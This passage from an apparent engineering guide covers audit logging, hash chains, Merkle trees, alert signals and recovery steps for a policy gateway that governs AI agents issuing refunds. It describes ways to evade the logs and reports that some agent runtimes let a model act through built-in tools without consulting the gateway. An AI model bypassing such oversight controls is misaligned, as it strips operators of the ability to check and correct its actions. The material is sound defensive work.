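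OPA can upload a record of each decision to a log server. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, a record includes the input, the rule queried, the result, the time and the revision of each bundle. This is most of what an investigator needs to repeat the decision. But OPA can't detect whether the gateway enforced the decision or reused it for later calls, so other parts of the platform have to record that.

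| What to record | Why | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| The normalised call, with every argument | To repeat the decision | Gateway |
| The user and every agent in the delegation chain | To show whose authority the call used | Gateway |
| The version and hash of each bundle | To find the rules and policy data in force | Decision service |
| Replies from other systems that the rules consulted | To repeat decisions that relied on outside facts | Decision service |
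| The verdict and the rules behind it | To find every call that a bad rule let through | Decision service |
| Whether the answer came from a cache, and from which earlier decision | To trace a reused permit to its source | Gateway |
| Whether the gateway forwarded, blocked or held the call | To catch a gateway that ignores refusals | Gateway |
| What the tool did | To show whether money moved | Payment system |

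*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record that also covers human approvals, the documents an agent had read and the version of its code. The record would omit the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and raises privacy problems.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched logs of a simulated prompt injection for the one relevant policy check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, while a search by field returned only the right one. The researchers chose the queries themselves and compared their design with a very basic log, so a mature logging product would probably do better than the text search.

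### Hiding personal data can prevent replay

A refund record may contain a customer's name, address and complaint. OPA can remove or replace such fields before it uploads a record, and it lists the fields it changed.

Hiding fields in the audit log can cause a later replay, which evaluates the recorded call again, to return the wrong decision. If the team hides the refund amount, the rule that permits refunds under $500 has no amount to check, so a replay refuses even a $20 refund. A missing amount also disables a Cedar forbid rule that reads it, so a replay can permit a refund that was originally refused. The team should therefore hide only fields that no rule reads. A build step can compare the hidden fields with the fields the rules read and reject a policy bundle if they overlap.

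Some fields are both sensitive and necessary, and published designs treat them differently:

- *KYA* (2026) stores full prompts, responses and tool arguments. This is the best choice for replay and the worst if the log leaks.
- *Mandato* (2026) can replace a sensitive value with a hash. Anyone who later produces the original can prove that it matches, but a replay needs that original. The hash should include a secret random value, since an attacker could otherwise find a phone number by hashing every possible number.
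- Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record's contents with a separate key. An auditor who is investigating three calls gets three keys and can't read the others.

The third design suits the example platform best. It also lets the team erase personal data by destroying keys, but deleting only a record's key erases nothing, because the software can recalculate it from the key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the team must destroy or replace the batch key. But their formula derives the batch key from a master secret, so anyone who still has that secret can calculate the batch key again.

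*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) deletes the encrypted contents of a log entry but keeps the row, including the verdict and a hash of the contents. The log still passes its integrity check, but nobody can replay a decision once its arguments are deleted. A team should therefore keep the contents for longer than it expects a bad policy to go unnoticed.

### Records that never reach the log

Styra's *Decision Masking* places OPA's rules for hiding log fields in the policy bundle, so an attacker who can publish the $50,000 limit can also hide the amounts. OPA also accepts rules that drop whole records, so a few extra lines could remove every permitted refund from the log. Dropping a record doesn't leave the list of missing fields that masking does.

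Records can also disappear without a malicious rule. If an operator has set a maximum number of records per second, OPA discards any above it, so an attacker could keep a refund out of the log by making many other calls at the same time. OPA can save replies from functions such as `http.send` for use in a replay. If these replies make a record too large to upload, OPA removes them and uploads the rest of the record.

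Each gateway should number its calls and send its own record of each one by a separate route. A program can then find missing records by comparing the gateway's records with the decision service's. To test this, a tester can publish a rule in staging that drops refund records and check that the program raises an alert.

### A hash chain and a Merkle tree with four records

An attacker may also try to alter the log afterwards. Suppose it contains four records:

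1. A refund of $20, permitted
2. A refund of $60,000, refused
3. A refund of $49,000, permitted
4. An order lookup, permitted

A hash chain combines each record with the hash before it. Here H is the hash function, r1 to r4 are the records, and "start" is a fixed value:

```
h1 = H(start, r1)
h2 = H(h1, r2)
h3 = H(h2, r3)
h4 = H(h3, r4)
```

A program checks the log by recalculating the hashes from the beginning and reporting the first mismatch, as the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) does. If an attacker changes $49,000 to $49 in record 3, the recalculated hash no longer matches h3.

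But the hash function is public, so an attacker who can write to the whole log can also recalculate h3 and h4. The altered chain then passes the check. To expose the change, the team needs a copy of the original h4 in a place the attacker can't reach.

A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* also explains it with four records:

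```
A  = H(r1)      B  = H(r2)      C = H(r3)      D = H(r4)
AB = H(A, B)    CD = H(C, D)
root = H(AB, CD)
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the team gives an auditor that record, D and AB. The auditor calculates C, then CD, then the root, and compares the result with a trusted copy of the root. The auditor does not see the other three records. For 360,000 records, the proof needs 19 hashes. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), Merkle trees can also efficiently prove that a newer log contains everything in an older one.

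The table shows which changes to the four records a check would find. A Merkle tree needs the same outside copy of its root.

| Change | Chain alone | Chain, with h4 also stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Change the amount in record 3 | Found | Found |
| Delete record 2, or swap records 2 and 3 | Found | Found |
| Delete record 4, or records 3 and 4 | Missed | Found |
| Change record 3 and recalculate h3 and h4 | Missed | Found |
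| Write "$49" in record 3 from the start | Missed | Missed |
| Never record the refund | Missed | Missed |

An attacker can delete the end of a log protected only by a hash chain without being detected, because no later record refers to the missing ones. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for screen-sharing assistants, states that its check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

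The less often the team stores the latest hash, the more records an attacker can delete from the end of the log without detection. If the team stores it every 10 seconds, an attacker could delete up to 500 recent records from the example platform's log without causing a mismatch. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests that high-risk systems store the hash after every privileged action. The example platform could do so after every refund.

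The copies should go to write-once storage with different administrators. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records, or about $99 a day for this platform. They consider it justified when organisations in a dispute have no neutral party they both trust. A company checking its own log doesn't need a blockchain.

A hash can't show that a record was true when the logger wrote it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach describe a guarantee that covers only events from before the logger turned malicious, and they note that nobody knows when that happened. This makes the payment system's own list of refunds essential, since a compromised gateway or decision service can't rewrite it.

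### How the designs performed in tests

In the five-plane architecture, Tallam proposes one signed record per decision. The record holds the full delegation chain, the decision, the policy clauses behind it and links to related records. Each system that enforces the decision adds a signed report of what it did. A hash chain joins the records, and the system periodically issues an attestation stating the chain's latest hash.

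Tallam tested this on a small implementation by deleting one record at a random position, 2,000 times. The bare chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions, missing only those of the last record. The chain with the attestation revealed all of them.

The 88.2% detection rate therefore depends mostly on the length of the logs. If a log has n records, a random deletion removes the last one with probability 1/n, so a miss rate of 11.8% implies logs of eight or nine records. In a log of 360,000 records, a bare chain would almost never miss a random deletion. But attackers don't choose at random, and one who deleted only the newest record would go undetected every time.

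Tallam also checked what an investigator could reconstruct from incomplete records. Across 1,000 simulated workflows, the reconstruction never ruled out an action that had happened, and adding records never made it less complete.

These tests used the same simulated setup as Tallam's timings. The reported deletion test didn't cover altered records, false records or the removal of several records at once. The tests also didn't include a stolen signing key or a suppressed attestation, which Tallam names as remaining risks.

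Bindschaedler and colleagues tried more kinds of tampering on a log of 10,000 simulated events. They made each kind of change at 10 positions, including the last two.

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

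The 90% again depends on which positions were chosen, since one of the 10 was the final record. The tree exposed that change because it already contained a hash of the record. An attacker who could also rewrite the tree would go undetected unless someone had an outside copy.

Neither design can reveal a call that bypassed the recorder. A team can run two separate tests on a staging copy of its log. In the first, it deletes the last record. In the second, it changes an old record and recalculates every later hash. The comparison with the outside copy should fail in both tests.

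### Signals that something is wrong

An intact log is useful only if something prompts the team to look at it. These five signals cover different attacks, and all of them sometimes raise false alarms:

| Signal | When to alert | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gateways report different policy versions | After three minutes | A slow staged release, or a gateway that has just restarted |
| Refused refunds fall sharply | At fewer than 10 in ten minutes, if 30 is normal | An approved increase in the limit, or a quiet night |
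| The payment system has a refund with no decision record | Five minutes after the refund | A late log upload, or a refund that staff issued by hand |
| A test request that must fail succeeds | Immediately | A test account in the wrong group |
| Repeating a decision gives a different answer | Immediately for refunds | A hidden field, or an outside fact that has changed |

A bad rule usually shows up more clearly in refusals than in permits. Suppose 1% of calls request a refund, and a tenth of those ask for between $500 and $50,000. In ten minutes, the platform normally permits about 270 refunds and refuses 30. Under the $50,000 limit, it permits all 300. Permits rise by only 11%, which could easily happen by chance, but refusals fall to zero. If traffic were steady, chance alone would push refusals below 10 in a ten-minute period only about once in three years. Traffic varies through the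 day, so the team should compare each period with the same hour in earlier weeks. Adding Dana to the refunds group would barely affect either number.

The missing-record signal is the one that detects agents bypassing the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes, the programs that run agents, with their built-in tools still switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without consulting the gateway. In such a case, the gateway's log could pass every integrity check because it would contain no record of the call. A tester can check the signal by issuing a refund directly through a staging payment system and confirming that an alert follows within five minutes.

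Scheduled test requests are probably the fastest way to notice a bad refund rule. Once a minute, a program sends each gateway two refund requests on a dummy order, one for about $600 and one for about $20. The gateway must refuse the first and allow the second. The second request is needed because a gateway whose decision service is down would also refuse the first. The program varies the amounts slightly so that the answers don't come from the cache. The 60 requests a minute add 2% to the platform's load and would expose the $50,000 limit in little more than a minute.

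An attacker who knew which accounts were dummies could write a rule that treats only those accounts correctly, so the team should change the dummy accounts often.

The last signal comes from a check Tallam suggests for catching a compromised decision service. A separate engine re-evaluates recorded calls under the recorded policy, and a different answer suggests that the original service didn't follow that policy. The check fails if the service also falsified the recorded call, which is another reason to compare its records with the gateway's.

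### The order of recovery

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes replay tools, but its threat model doesn't specify an order for recovery steps. The order matters because some steps undo others if a team takes them too early.

1. Stop high-risk actions. The team uses the stop command to halt refunds and outgoing emails, or all calls if it can't tell what the attacker changed.
2. Preserve the evidence. The team copies the logs, the outside copies of hashes and the policy store's history. From each of the 30 decision services, it also copies the active bundle, the engine configuration and the contents of memory. The copies go to an account that control-plane administrators can't alter. This has to happen before anyone restarts a machine, because a restart erases caches and perhaps the attacker's program.
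3. Restore the configuration and keys from a trusted source, such as an offline backup. The team rebuilds any machine the attacker may have controlled and replaces the signing keys and stolen credentials. If it published the new policy first, a service that still trusted the attacker's key could accept the attacker's next bundle.
4. Publish a known-good policy under a new version number. Yesterday's copy isn't necessarily good, so someone has to compare both the rules and the policy data with their approvals.
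5. Clear the decision caches and cancel access tokens, unused permits and emergency passes. If the team cleared the caches before step 4, they could fill up again with answers from the bad policy. Any refunds that the gateways were holding need new decisions too.
6. Evaluate the past decisions again under the correct policy.

Refunds can resume after step 5, once the test requests give the right answers at all 30 gateways. The investigation in step 6 may take days, and customers don't have to wait for it.

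### Replaying 360,000 decisions

Reviewing 360,000 decisions by hand would take 12,000 hours at two minutes each. A policy engine that needs 10 milliseconds per decision can repeat them all in an hour.

The team evaluates each recorded call under the correct policy and compares the new answer with the old one. About 3,600 of the calls were refund requests, and about 360 of those asked for between $500 and $50,000. The answers differ only for these 360, which the bad policy permitted and the correct policy refuses. Reviewing them takes the team about 12 hours. For each one, it checks in the payment system whether the money left and, if so, tries to recover it.

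A few details affect whether the list is complete:

- The comparison should cover the whole answer. Two policies may both permit an order lookup, while only one of them hides the customer's address.
- The team should also look for refusals that turn into permits, because a bad policy may have turned away customers who were entitled to a refund.
- Rules that depend on the time need the recorded time, not the time of the replay.
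- The correct policy may need a fact that the bad one never requested. If the attacker removed a check on who owns an order, the log contains no reply about the owner. The team has to review such calls by hand or find the fact elsewhere.
- The replay should start well before the first known bad decision, because the attacker may have made earlier changes that nobody has found.

### Why the replay needs old policy data

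Suppose the bad policy had instead removed the group check from 10:00 to 12:00, so that any employee could issue refunds. Dana was in the refunds group until 11:00, and Eli joined it at 13:00. Each issued a $100 refund at 10:30. The next day, the team replays both with the current list of members.

| Refund at 10:30 | Right answer at the time | Replay with the current list |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's | Permit | Refuse, which is a false alarm |
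| Eli's | Refuse | Permit, which hides a bad refund |

The team could clear up Dana's case in a few minutes, but it would never look at Eli's because the answer didn't change. Without the membership list from 10:30, the team can't use a replay to determine which of these refunds were correct.

OPA's decision record identifies the policy data by the bundle's revision but doesn't contain it, so the team has to archive every bundle, including its policy data, for as long as it keeps the replayable records. If the pipeline publishes a 10-megabyte bundle every five minutes, the archive grows by about 2.9 gigabytes a day. At the 512 bytes per record that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, the log grows by about 2.2 gigabytes a day, so the archive roughly doubles the storage.

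If the attacker changed the policy data, a replay using an exact copy of the old data reproduces the attack. For example, if Dana's false membership were still in the list, the replay would permit her refunds again. The policy data store therefore has to record who made each change, when, and who approved it, so that the team can remove the false entries and keep the genuine ones.

A drill in staging tests all of this together. One group publishes a bad rule, makes 20 forbidden refunds and changes several people's membership halfway through. A second group, which doesn't know the details, carries out the recovery. Its replay should list those 20 refunds and no others.
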